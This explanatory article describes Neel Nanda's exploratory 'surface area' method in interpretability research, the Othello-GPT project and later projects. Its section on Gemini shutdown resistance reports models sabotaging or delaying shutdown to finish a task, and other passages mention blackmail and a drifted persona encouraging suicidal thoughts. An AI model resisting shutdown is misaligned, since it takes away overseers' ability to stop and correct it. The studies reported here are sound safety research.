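# Gaining surface area: Neel Nanda's exploration stage of research

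## What the method is and why Nanda recommends it

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, an AI lab. Researchers in this field use the internals of AI models to study how they work. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists of a huge number of values called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the model predicts text well. When the model processes text, it computes more numbers, called activations, which lead to its prediction of the next word. Anyone with a copy of the model can print out all of these numbers, but it is much harder to tell what they do together. No programmer wrote the calculation down, so researchers try to work it out after training.

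Nanda studied mathematics at Cambridge and worked under the interpretability researcher Chris Olah at the AI company Anthropic. He has mentored 50 junior researchers, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Much of Nanda's written advice concerns an early phase of research he calls "gaining surface area", in which researchers run many quick experiments to learn how a system behaves before they have a hypothesis worth testing. The advice draws on his experience supervising more than twenty papers. He warns that this experience heavily influences his advice, which may not work for other people.

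### Four stages

Nanda divides research into four stages. In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem. Once there is a problem, the researcher moves to exploration, gathering information and looking for the right questions with no fixed hypothesis. Understanding begins when the researcher has hypotheses definite enough to write down, and it lasts until testing has convinced the researcher that they are true or false. In distillation, the researcher reduces the findings to a few claims, supports them with evidence strong enough to persuade a sceptic who was not involved, and writes them up.

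Two of Nanda's example questions show where exploration ends and understanding starts. A researcher might begin by asking what changes inside a language model when its developers train it further to act as a chat assistant, which no single experiment can answer. Later, the researcher might ask whether chat models store a summary of the user's message at the special marker that ends the user's turn. The researcher can think of evidence for and against this second idea. Exploration is the work of getting from the vague question to the specific one. Nanda thinks that working out what is happening, and what the plan should be, often takes more than half of a project.

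In practice, exploration and hypothesis testing overlap. People who are exploring make small guesses and test them within minutes, and people who are well into testing a hypothesis return to exploration when an experiment turns out not to make sense.

### Where the term comes from

Nanda's shortest definition of surface area is "associated knowledge, understanding, intuition, etc.", which appears in a footnote to advice for newcomers, last revised in September 2025. That is loose, and his earlier explanation is more helpful. Nanda (2022), in *Real-Time Research Recording*, presented a video of himself studying a toy model, and Garrett Baker asked in the comments what "surface area" meant. Nanda answered that it is more like carrying around a list of confusing phenomena, somewhat useful ideas, and hooks for what to investigate next than having a full understanding. He used the idea to check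 whether he had any grip on a problem, and then to ask what would give him more.

Baker had raised the subject by admitting a mistake. Baker had multiplied weights together and graphed the results, and the graphs were occasionally interesting, but without a theory of what the network was doing, Baker had no follow-up question to ask. Nanda replied that making and testing guesses works pretty well, and called starting without any hypothesis a "valid but harder" alternative.

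A year later he rated it more highly. In *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a September 2023 interview with The Inside View, Nanda described three modes of research. Sometimes he has a guess and looks for results that would confirm it. Sometimes the guess is going suspiciously well, so he tries to break it, which he calls red-teaming. And sometimes a system confuses him, so he tries to gain surface area by plotting things or following his curiosity. He said that this last mode had been the most productive for him and that his biggest insights seemed to come from it. This is his recollection of his own successes, and it doesn't include a count of the explorations that led nowhere. By 2025 he had made exploration a stage of its own in his account of how research goes.

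(The term has nothing to do with the "luck surface area" of Nanda's career advice to Wiblin, which means putting oneself where surprisingly good things can happen.)

### The routine

The researcher usually starts by talking to the model and reading its answers, along with any reasoning it writes before answering. The researcher then varies the prompt one detail at a time. This is already a causal test, because if deleting a sentence from the prompt makes the behaviour vanish, the sentence mattered. Nanda's advice is "Don't be a purist", which he directs at some people in the field who look down on methods like these, which ignore the model's internals.

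Nanda also recommends reading the data early, including individual examples and not just averages. In his experience, datasets are often quite bad, and sometimes most of the work in a project is noticing the flaws and building a better dataset.

Then there are the standard tools for looking inside:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for a direction in the activations corresponding to some concept, such as whether a sentence is true.
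- Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model is writing, to see how the text changes.
- The logit lens shows which word the model would predict if its calculation stopped at a middle layer.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits the activations into many units, only a few of them active at once, in the hope that a person can put a label on each. Nanda recommends it especially when the researcher does not know what to look for.
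- An attribution graph approximates the model's calculation on one prompt as a diagram of such units and their effects on each other.

An exercise that Nanda sets for beginners shows the scale of these experiments. The beginner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs a small model on all of them, averages its activations over each group, and subtracts the sad average from the happy one. The beginner then adds the resulting vector to the small model's activations while it responds to other prompts, and has a language model rate how happy the responses sound. If the ratings go up, the vector has something to do with happiness. The results depend heavily on how strongly the vector is applied, so it is worth trying several strengths.

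Whatever the tool, the researcher plots the results often and in different ways. Nanda works in notebooks, which run code a piece at a time and show each result immediately. He tries code out on the smallest model that will do, and keeps results in a plain table from which he can draw any graph he thinks of. He also recommends keeping a running log of findings and a separate "highlights" document for the striking ones, because connections between them are easier to spot when they are side by side. His fullest written record of this process covers a twenty-hour project on a model that plays the board game Othello.

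People still get stuck, which Nanda thinks is largely a matter of skill. He suggests setting a timer for five minutes and writing down things to be curious about, or possible explanations for whatever is confusing. If the obstacle is missing background knowledge, spending half a day learning it is fine.

### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers still need to set priorities when they have no hypothesis. Nanda's criterion is information per unit time, meaning how much they are likely to learn from an experiment divided by how long it takes. He applies it informally, without numbers, and it strongly favours quick work.

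Suppose one experiment takes ten minutes and has a 15% chance of teaching the researcher something, while another takes 16 hours and has a 90% chance. Six short experiments fit into an hour, so they yield 6 × 0.15 = 0.9 useful results an hour on average. The long one yields 0.9 / 16, or about 0.06. The long experiment is better only if its result is worth more than 16 times as much as a short one's.

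This overstates the case for short experiments a bit, since filling 16 hours would take 96 of them and the promising ideas would probably run out well before that. But it also leaves out that a researcher can use what they learn in the first ten minutes to change the next ten, while with a 16-hour experiment they have to wait until it ends to change course. Nanda accepts that some experiments, such as training a new model, can't be quick, but he suggests training on less data first or building in a check that exposes a failure early.

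Nanda thinks that early in a project, when researchers don't yet know what is going on, it is hard to judge which experiments will be the most useful but fairly easy to judge which are easy to do. In the ratio of information gained to time spent, the time is the part a researcher knows, which is a good reason to rely on it when choosing experiments.

His rules of thumb put the criterion on a clock:

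| Time | Nanda's advice |
|---|---|
| Every few minutes | Make a new plot, or do so faster if the experiments allow |
| Before any experiment over 30 minutes | Stop and think of alternatives: is this really the fastest way to learn? |
| Every hour or two | Step back and ask whether there is any progress |
| Two hours without learning anything (first, throwaway projects) | Try another approach; after two or three dead ends, another problem is fine |
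| Five hours without learning anything (fuller projects) | Probably try another approach |
| Two days without learning anything (fuller projects) | Seriously consider moving to something else |

Nanda chose the thresholds by judgement, but the invented numbers above give a feel for them. If each ten-minute experiment has an independent 15% chance of success, twelve in a row will all fail about 14% of the time (0.85 to the power of 12). Two hours of failures are therefore little more than a hint that the approach is exhausted. Thirty failures in a row, which take five hours, happen less than 1% of the time. It makes sense to act on the hint in a throwaway project, where little is lost by switching, but to wait when more is invested. Nanda also warns that people who switch constantly never learn anything properly.

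### Why explore first

Nanda recommends the method partly because he thinks junior researchers get stuck at the beginning of a project by believing they are in the understanding stage when they are still in exploration. They think they should have a clear goal, a hypothesis and an obvious next step, and they feel bad because they have none of these. If Nanda is right, urging them to think harder about their hypothesis makes things worse, and they need a set of things to try and permission to be confused for a while.

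The deeper argument for exploring first is that hypothesis testing works well when the researcher can list the possible explanations and the true one is on the list. In a young field it often isn't, and Nanda holds that researchers should normally give most of their probability to "something I haven't thought of yet." Suppose a researcher gives explanation A 15%, explanation B 5%, and everything not yet thought of the remaining 80%. An experiment then rules out B, with a result that was equally likely under A and under all the rest. A rises from 15% to just under 16%. The test was sound, but the researcher has learned very little from it and would have done better to spend the time finding out what belongs in the 80%.

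For example, Nanda studied a small network that had learned modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face. He told The Inside View that the network treats the numbers as rotations around a circle and combines them with trigonometric identities. He had not expected this at all. A project that set out to decide between the natural guesses about how a network adds would have tested the wrong ones.

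An explorer should still make guesses, but without committing to one. When The Inside View's interviewer recalled that Nanda had elsewhere stressed the need to be open to surprise, Nanda replied that both things are true. Someone who can come up with four explanations in five minutes is in a far stronger position than someone who comes up with none, even if all four are probably wrong, because it is hard to notice what is surprising without expectations. This also answers Baker's complaint about interesting pictures that led nowhere.

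Nanda thinks researchers can act on guesses that are probably wrong, because believing something false for a while does little harm if they move fast, try by reflex to disprove each new belief, and keep getting different kinds of information. A false belief will then soon conflict with a result. Studying a single prompt in depth is fine for the same reason, though it would be poor evidence for a general claim. He considers too much scepticism a fault at this stage, since a researcher who never follows up an unproven idea will not find out what it implies. Most of the strict checking comes later, in the understanding stage.

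This kind of exploration needs short feedback loops, meaning a short time between having an idea for an experiment and seeing its result. A confused researcher has to run many experiments in sequence, because each result shapes the next idea, so extra staff or computers do not help much. Nanda says that mechanistic interpretability has much shorter loops than other kinds of machine learning research. He hopes his advice is useful in any empirical science with short loops, and possibly beyond. The case for exploring this freely is much weaker when one experiment takes three months, because a false belief can go uncorrected for that long.

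### Research taste, and when to stop

Tracking time can help a researcher notice that an approach is going nowhere, but choosing which odd result to pursue takes what Nanda calls research taste, the intuitions and judgment that guide open-ended research decisions. His meaning is wider than the common one, the ability to pick a good problem, and covers, for instance, judging whether an anomaly is a clue or an artefact. He experiences taste as excitement about unexpected structure or a flinch away from a mess. He thinks this gut feeling rests on knowledge of how models work and a picture of what matters in the field, along with enough conviction to get through setbacks.

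Taste is slow to learn because it can take months to find out whether a research decision was right, and Nanda observes that people generally gain conviction well before they gain correct intuitions. Exploration gives researchers the most freedom at the point where judgment matters most, and beginners have little judgment. Nanda says exploration should feel like play in the long run, but he tells newcomers not to worry about that yet, since following one's curiosity works only when it is well calibrated. The timers and the two-hour rule partly substitute for taste while people are still developing it. So can a mentor, whose answers a student can try to predict before asking.

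Exploration should end when the researcher knows the problem well enough to write down specific hypotheses of some interest and has an idea of what evidence would count for or against them. Nanda warns against stopping at the first plausible hypothesis. Before moving on, he would ask whether any anomalies remain unexplained, whether other hypotheses would fit the same results, and whether a few more experiments would add surface area. He thinks exploration fails mainly when researchers get attached to one or two early ideas.

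That warning is in tension with the use of a clock to prompt the researcher to move on. Nanda answers that some people get stuck in rabbit holes and others never settle on anything, so each should take the advice that corrects their own fault. This is sensible, but it relies heavily on researchers knowing their own habits. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, described their team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving problems directly. As part of that change, the team set firmer outer limits on exploration: a time-box, after which the researcher must take stock, and a proxy task, an objective test that a researcher can run today and that tracks progress towards the real goal.

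## Othello-GPT: a twenty-hour project recorded step by step

In 2023 Nanda spent about twenty hours, mostly over a weekend, studying a small model that plays the board game Othello. He then published an account of what he had tried, in order, including what didn't work. He reconstructed it from his research notes and calls it somewhat stylised. Other researchers have since checked the project's result.

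### The model and the puzzle

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs, in any direction, between itself and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A single move can flip discs far away, and a disc can change colour many times, so working out the current position from a list of moves takes some work.

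In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of squares and learned to predict the next one. They did not give it the rules or tell it that there was a board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When they retrained it without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the rate rose to just 0.02%, so memorised games could not explain its accuracy.

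Li and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations to find out whether it tracked the state of the board. For each square, a linear probe computes three scores, for black, white and empty, each a weighted sum of the model's 512 activations. The highest score is the probe's answer. Because a linear probe can compute so little itself, its success suggests that the model has already computed the answer. A non-linear probe has an extra layer, so it may compute things that the model has not.

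The linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. The best non-linear probe got 1.7% wrong. Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the non-linear probe's output showed a board with one disc changed, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the new board. The model was evidently using the board state, but seemed to store it in a form that linear probes could not extract.

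Nanda explained why this bothered him in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. He expected models to store features as directions in their activations, which a linear probe can find, and much of his approach to interpretability relied on this. His best guess was that the model held some simpler features in linear form and that the non-linear probe was computing the colours from them. He didn't know what those features were, so his guess was too vague to test when he started.

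### Playing, plotting and getting stuck

Nanda knew nothing about Othello, so he spent 30 to 60 minutes playing against a program. He also built tools to visualize boards and games. The graphics took about four hours, a fifth of the project, which he thinks was far too much.

Nanda's one definite idea was to take apart one of the existing non-linear probes, but that looked tedious, so he began with something easy to measure. Othello-GPT has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7. Each contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves, and a block of 2,048 neurons, which process it. Every part adds its output to a running total, and the model converts the final total into a score for each possible move. A researcher can therefore calculate how much each part directly raised or lowered a score. On a few moves from an arbitrary game, the neurons in layers 5 and 6 and the attention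 heads in layer 7 had the largest direct effects.

Nanda plotted which earlier moves each attention head attended to, and saw that some heads attended only to moves with the same parity (odd or even) as the current one. Since the players alternate, these heads were separating one player's moves from the other's. This was his first clue to the answer, but he did not recognise it as one.

### Two games that differ in one move

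He turned to activation patching, a technique for finding which parts of a model are responsible for a difference in its output. The researcher chooses two inputs that differ in one detail, runs the model on both, and copies an activation from the first run into the second. If the second output moves towards the first, that activation carries information about the detail. Using inputs that are otherwise the same separates the effect of that detail from the effects of everything they share.

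Nanda wanted two games that reached similar positions by different moves, but couldn't see how to construct them. He settled for a crude pair, taking the first 30 moves of an arbitrary game and changing only the last one, from H0 to G0. He letters the rows and numbers the columns from zero. Square C0 was a legal next move after H0 but not after G0. He could therefore copy activations from the model's H0 run into its G0 run and measure how much of C0's score this restored, from 0 for no change to 1 for full recovery.

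He copied whole layers and found that the neurons in layers 0, 5 and 6 mattered most. He compared the attention patterns of the two games and again noticed nothing, though the plots contained alternating bands, which in hindsight were the same clue as before. Next he compared how strongly each neuron directly affected C0's score in the two runs, and only about ten differed much. After a detour to look at neurons in general, he began patching individual neurons. There were about 16,000, so he tried only those whose activations had changed most.

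Nanda first patched in the other direction, copying values from the G0 run into the H0 run to see what would break. No neuron was necessary. This did not surprise him much, because training had randomly switched off parts of the model, which encourages backups to form. If he had stopped there, he could easily have concluded that no single neuron was worth studying. But when he copied neuron values from the H0 run into the G0 run, neuron 1393 in layer 5 (L5N1393) restored 75% of the effect on its own.

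### What the neuron detects

Nanda dropped his other lines of inquiry to find out why this neuron mattered so much. He had already run the model on 50 games, about 3,000 moves, and he picked the 30 moves on which the neuron was most active. He inspected a few of the positions, then averaged all 30 in different ways. One average showed which squares were occupied, and another showed black discs as +1 and white discs as −1. A third reversed the signs on every other move to show whether discs belonged to the current player or the opponent, instead of their colour.

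Some of the positions had black on D1 and white on E2, and others had the reverse. Reversing the signs on alternate moves made them all match, with the player about to move holding E2 and the opponent holding D1. C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal, so a disc on C0 would trap the one on D1, and the neuron was detecting this particular reason for C0 to be a legal move.

Nanda doesn't remember exactly how he thought of reversing the signs. He had noticed that the neuron fired on alternate moves within a game, but on odd moves in some games and even moves in others. He looked at the examples that most activated some other neurons and found a few that also made sense only in these terms. He then wrote down a guess that linear probes might have failed because the model internally tracked "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) and "theirs" rather than black and white.

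### From a hunch to a test

With that note, Nanda moved from exploration to hypothesis testing. Let *m* be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let *t* be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc's colour, counting black as +1, is *m* × *t*. A linear probe can add multiples of *m* and *t*, but it cannot multiply them together. Across both players' turns, the direction for *m* corresponds to black half the time and white the other half, so it is little help in detecting black. On black's turns alone, *t* is always 1 and *m* equals the colour, so a linear probe trained only on those turns should work. If the model instead stored colours non-linearly, that probe would probably still fail.

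Nanda's instinct was to check many more neurons first. He was also late for work, and decided to train the probe straight away. He took several shortcuts:

- He trained separate probes on odd and even moves, because relabelling the discs for a single probe looked like more work.
- He read the activations after layer 6 because it was late enough to feel safe. The board turned out to be complete by layer 4.
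- He guessed the training settings, having never trained a probe before.
- He left out the first and last five moves, where the model behaves oddly, which made his task somewhat easier than the original one.

The probes were nearly perfectly accurate. The one trained on black's turns also worked fairly well on white's turns once he swapped "mine" and "theirs", and the directions the two probes found were almost exact opposites. This is better evidence than the accuracy alone, because it is what one would expect if the representation changes sign every turn.

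To see whether the model used these directions, he reversed the activations along the direction for one square. The predicted moves changed roughly as they should if that disc were flipped. But he had to adjust the strength of the edit by hand, and in one case he moved it to an earlier layer. He tried only a handful of examples and called this the weakest part of the work.

### Breadth and narrowness

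In this project, broad plots twice left Nanda stuck. He made progress by asking why one neuron affected the score of one square when one move changed. Exploration can therefore be narrower than the advice to plot everything and follow one's curiosity suggests. Nanda drew the same lesson, and thinks newcomers are too reluctant to take on questions that feel small.

The surveys were still useful. They took little effort, and without them Nanda would not have known which of 16,000 neurons to study. He used a wide range of tools on a narrow set of targets.

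It is hard to tell in advance whether a narrow question will be worth pursuing. After the probe worked, Nanda was easily drawn into inspecting one neuron after another, the kind of rabbit hole he warns against. L5N1393 quickly proved useful, but he couldn't have known beforehand that it would help him understand the whole board and not just C0.

### How the finding held up

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, repeated the work without most of the shortcuts. They trained a probe for every layer and tested the probes on 1,000 new games.

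| Method | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|
| Guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white and empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe for black, white and empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours and empty | 99.6% |

They also replaced the handful of edits with 1,000 test cases, counting how many legal moves on the altered board the model missed and how many illegal ones it predicted. Without an edit, the model made 2.72 errors on average. The older method, adjusting activations through a non-linear probe, reduced this to 0.12, and simply adding the linear probe's direction reduced it to 0.10. Lee ran all the paper's experiments, so the result did not depend on Nanda's hurried code.

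*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested the probes against a tougher baseline, which labels each disc by who placed it and ignores all later flips. This baseline gets 80% of squares right, more than the 74% Garg reports for the linear black-and-white probe, so that probe gave no evidence that the model was tracking flips. The linear mine-and-theirs probe reached 99%, against a baseline of 81%. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) found that such probes also work on models trained on variants of the game.

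The clue Nanda overlooked was also real. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg confirmed that some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) found both kinds even in a single-layer model. Nanda had this evidence on his screen before he had heard of L5N1393, but he had no hypothesis that would have helped him see what it meant.

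There were also many neurons like L5N1393. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), a project from Nanda's training programme, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. For about 75% of these patterns, they found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that almost perfectly detected either the pattern or a small group of patterns including it. Nanda was lucky to learn so much from one neuron, but he could have learned the same thing from many others.

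It is harder to explain how the model works out who owns each disc. A program would update the board after every move, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers in which to process up to 59 moves. Lin and colleagues think it combines many local rules that are usually right. For example, if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the errors. They think there is probably no neat overall algorithm, though they could not rule one out. A commenter objected that even a neat algorithm would look like a mass of local checks if a network ran all its steps in parallel.

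*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 with short rules about the board. Switching off the neurons for a given pattern hurt the model's predictions more when that pattern made the move legal than when another pattern did. But the effect was incomplete, which suggests that other mechanisms contribute.

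Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) reinterpreted the linear finding in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. They again got 99% accuracy with linear probes, which use 192 separate directions, three for each square, but they could recover those directions from a more compact code that represents squares and ownership separately and then combines them. Nanda's directions are real, but they may be projections of this richer structure.

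Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that late in the game the model often identifies the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable, perhaps by a simpler method that doesn't require it. The result also comes from a model trained on random games. A version trained on championship games can accept a next move after one sequence and reject it after another that leads to the same board, according to work by Vafa and colleagues cited in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026).

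### Nanda's doubts about copying it

Nanda warns against generalising from one example and thinks he was pretty lucky that the project yielded so much. He also had advantages a beginner would lack. He had written the software library he used for patching, he knew from experience what kinds of calculation are natural for such models, and Li and colleagues had published their model, data and code. The twenty hours don't include the write-up, which took a month of spare time.

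Nanda says he has no idea whether others should try to work this fast, especially people new to the field, because knowing which checks can wait takes experience. When a reader said the project had made them want to try something similar, he replied that his later sprints had been much less successful. He attributed this partly to not setting aside enough time for them.

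## Three later projects and the dispute over how free exploration should be

Nanda took up Othello-GPT because a result about a toy model bothered him. By December 2025, his team was advising researchers to follow their curiosity more carefully. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still calls curiosity a powerful source of insight, but it limits where exploration should start, how long it should last and what it has to produce.

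The team wants researchers to start in a "robustly useful setting", one that resembles future AI systems in important ways and is likely to produce interesting behaviour. Examples include models that reason at length before answering, and deployed models that deceive people. Toy models don't qualify, because researchers can too easily spend months on quirks that larger models don't share. The team would still accept a project on a toy model, but would want a more convincing case for it. By this standard, the Othello-GPT project would have needed a stronger justification.

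The next limit is the time-box. The team aims for two weeks but thinks the right length depends on the project. The exact length matters less than setting it in advance and stopping at the end to take stock, ideally with someone outside the project. Until then, researchers can follow their curiosity freely, though they should ask every few days what the big idea is. If they reach the end without finding a proxy task, they can have one extension, also of fixed length. An appendix lets them continue if they have ideas or see signs of progress, as long as they choose to do so deliberately.

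Finally, researchers should validate their findings on a proxy task, which they can choose afterwards to fit the insight. The task can be as simple as predicting that a certain intervention will have a certain effect, but the team wants evidence that goes beyond interpretability's own concepts. Suppose a researcher thinks a model can tell when it is being tested. Finding a sparse autoencoder unit that seems to represent this, judging by the text that activates it, would be weak evidence. The researcher would have better evidence if steering the model with a vector made from test-related prompts changed how often it resorts to blackmail.

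The team often recommends a stricter version to early-stage researchers, in which they pick a tentative proxy task at the start, work on it for a few days and then reconsider. The team used this approach on transcripts from the training of Google's Gemini 3 Pro and found the work much less productive before it had a goal in mind.

### The lesson of the sparse autoencoders

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Adding up an autoencoder's active units rebuilds the model's activations, but never exactly. The researchers measured the error for a given number of active units and designed autoencoders that reduced it. Zero error would have been fantastic but was unrealistic, and they couldn't tell what a smaller error meant for what the tool could do. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post appeared, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned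 much in the first half of 2024.

The team learned more by trying to use the autoencoders for something. For example, they predicted that a classifier built on the units would perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, probes and steering vectors worked better. Autoencoders were good for finding things nobody was looking for, such as units that track whether a model can recall facts about the person or thing in a prompt. The team cut back its research on autoencoders as a result.

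This is odd evidence for restraining curiosity, because in early 2024 the team was already working towards an objective number, reconstruction error. It was a poor proxy by the team's own test, which is whether succeeding at a proxy task would convince the researcher that the real goal was closer. The episode is a good argument for checking findings against something that matters, but it doesn't help much in judging whether two weeks is long enough to explore. It also shows how a team can spend months working on a metric, which is what some critics of proxy tasks worry about.

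### Reasoning models and the word "Wait"

Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, whom Nanda's team supervised, studied reasoning models, which get extra training to work through a problem at length before answering. They wanted to know what this training adds to the base model, which has only learned to predict text. The December post includes an account of how the project unfolded, labelled as stylised.

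They began by taking text written by a reasoning model and comparing, at each token (a word or part of a word), the probabilities that the reasoning model and the base model gave to every possible next token. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the reasoning model gives token *w* the probability P(*w*) and the base model gives it Q(*w*), one form of the divergence is the sum of P(*w*) × log(P(*w*)/Q(*w*)) over all tokens. It is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. If the reasoning model gives "Wait" a 60% chance and the base model gives it 1%, that token contributes 0.6 × ln(60), or about 2.5.

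The models agreed almost everywhere. The big differences were at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider a step. Venhoff and Arcuschin then had the base model continue from "Wait" and found that it was decent at backtracking. This gave them the specific hypothesis that the base model can already carry out many reasoning steps but is bad at judging when to use them.

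To test this, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues built a hybrid of the two models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort 430,122 sentences of reasoning into categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a steering vector that makes the base model more likely to write that kind of sentence. The base model then writes the answer, while a classifier uses the reasoning model's activations to select the vector to apply at each point. The base model's weights stay the same.

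They measured how much of the gap in accuracy between the base model and the reasoning model the hybrid closed. Their best result was on 500 competition mathematics problems, with a reasoning model called QwQ-32B. They also tested versions with parts of the method removed or scrambled:

| Version | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% | 0% |
| One general vector, trained on reasoning text of all kinds | 76.8% | 58% |
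| General vector plus random directions | 77.2% | 60% |
| General vector plus trained vectors, chosen at random | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |
| Reasoning model | 86.4% | 100% |

The full hybrid steered only 12% of tokens, so the base model was evidently capable of much more than it normally showed. The evidence that reasoning models learn *when* to use these abilities is weaker. A general vector with no information about timing closed more than half of the gap, and choosing the right category at the right time added only about seven points of accuracy. The reasoning model also influenced more than timing, because the method tried each vector at several strengths and kept the token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability.

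Results for other pairs of models varied widely. The same 32-billion-parameter base model closed only 57% of the gap to a distilled model, which was trained to imitate the writing of another reasoning model. A base model with 8 billion parameters closed 3.5% of its gap on these problems.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, found a similar pattern in other models. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. In one trained model, more than 98% of token positions had barely changed, and in another more than 83%. They then had a base model write answers, but substituted the trained model's choice where the two disagreed strongly. Replacing fewer than 4% of tokens raised accuracy on a set of hard problems from about 8% to about 25%, matching the trained model. Training by imitation changed many more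 positions, which may help explain why the hybrid did worse with distilled models.

The differences are therefore concentrated in a few places, as the original comparison showed. But "Wait" was only a memorable example, since Meng and colleagues also found large changes at ordinary words such as "the" and at fragments of equations. The size of the change at a given word varied widely with context.

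### Why Gemini resisted shutdown

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism so they can finish a task. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Nanda's team recreated the scenario for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model uses a command to request maths problems one at a time and has to submit all its answers at the end. The third problem comes with a notice that the next request will shut the machine down. To comply, the model must make that request immediately, so it never submits its answers.

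Studying the internals of such a large model was expensive, so the team started by reading the reasoning that Gemini wrote after seeing the notice. In one version, the prompt told Gemini in advance to allow a shutdown. Whenever it failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to complete its task or at least save its progress. In 89% of these cases, it also wrote that the notice might be part of the real challenge. The team suspected that Gemini was confused by conflicting instructions, and predicted that clearer ones would stop the resistance.

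| Version | Immediate compliance (1,000 runs each) |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Prompt says to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Prompt says that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. The prediction was correct, and the team never had to look inside a model. But the clearer prompt also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes done nothing as its way of accepting a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may have come from that added instruction.

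The exact wording matters too. Palisade's own clarified prompts did not eliminate resistance, and when the team tried them in its version of the scenario, they were less effective than the team's prompts. Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted even with the team's fix. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Palisade's report on more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, confirms that behaviour depends on how strong and clear the instruction is. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which sets general rules, than when it was in the user's message.

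One commenter thought the team had missed the worrying part. Being shut down gets in the way of almost any goal, the commenter argued, so a capable model may work out that it should resist, and clear instructions might only outweigh that reasoning for now. Another commenter replied that the results could be explained by a model resisting in order to finish a particular task, without it having acquired a general drive to preserve itself. The critic answered that resisting in order to finish a task was the kind of reasoning to worry about. The proxy task confirmed what triggered the behaviour, but the experiments can't settle how worrying it is, since both sides would expect clear instructions to help and would expect a model to comply when it has nothing left to do.

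### The Assistant persona

Christina Lu's project with Jack Lindsey, who leads a small interpretability team at Anthropic, had much looser limits. It began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the helpful character that a chatbot normally plays. According to the December post, the researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal before they happened on an interesting pattern.

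Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. Each model answered the same 240 questions under five prompts per character, giving 1,200 answers for each character. After discarding answers in which the model did not take on the role, they averaged the activations to get a vector for each character. They then applied principal component analysis to these vectors. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on.

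The first direction was very similar in all three models, with reviewers and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. When the researchers added the model's ordinary, uninstructed answers, they landed just 3% of the way in from the consultants' end. On the next nine directions, these answers were much nearer the middle. The main difference between characters seemed to be how much they resembled the Assistant.

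The objective tests came after this. Lu and colleagues defined an "Assistant Axis" as the average activation for ordinary answers minus the average across the characters. Steering a model away from the Assistant made it more likely to identify as someone else, and strong steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Models also drifted away from the Assistant in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature. In one simulated conversation, a model that had drifted encouraged suicidal thoughts. The researchers reduced such behaviour by capping, which pulls activations back only when they leave the normal range along the axis. They report that this did not reduce the models' capabilities.

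The paper opens with the hypothesis that the Assistant corresponds to a direction or region among the activations, then tests it. Only the December post describes the undirected exploration that came first. The post acknowledges that the project might have produced nothing if the researchers had looked for proxy tasks from the beginning. A two-week limit with one two-week extension might also have ended it too early, depending on what counted as a sign of progress.

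### How much freedom?

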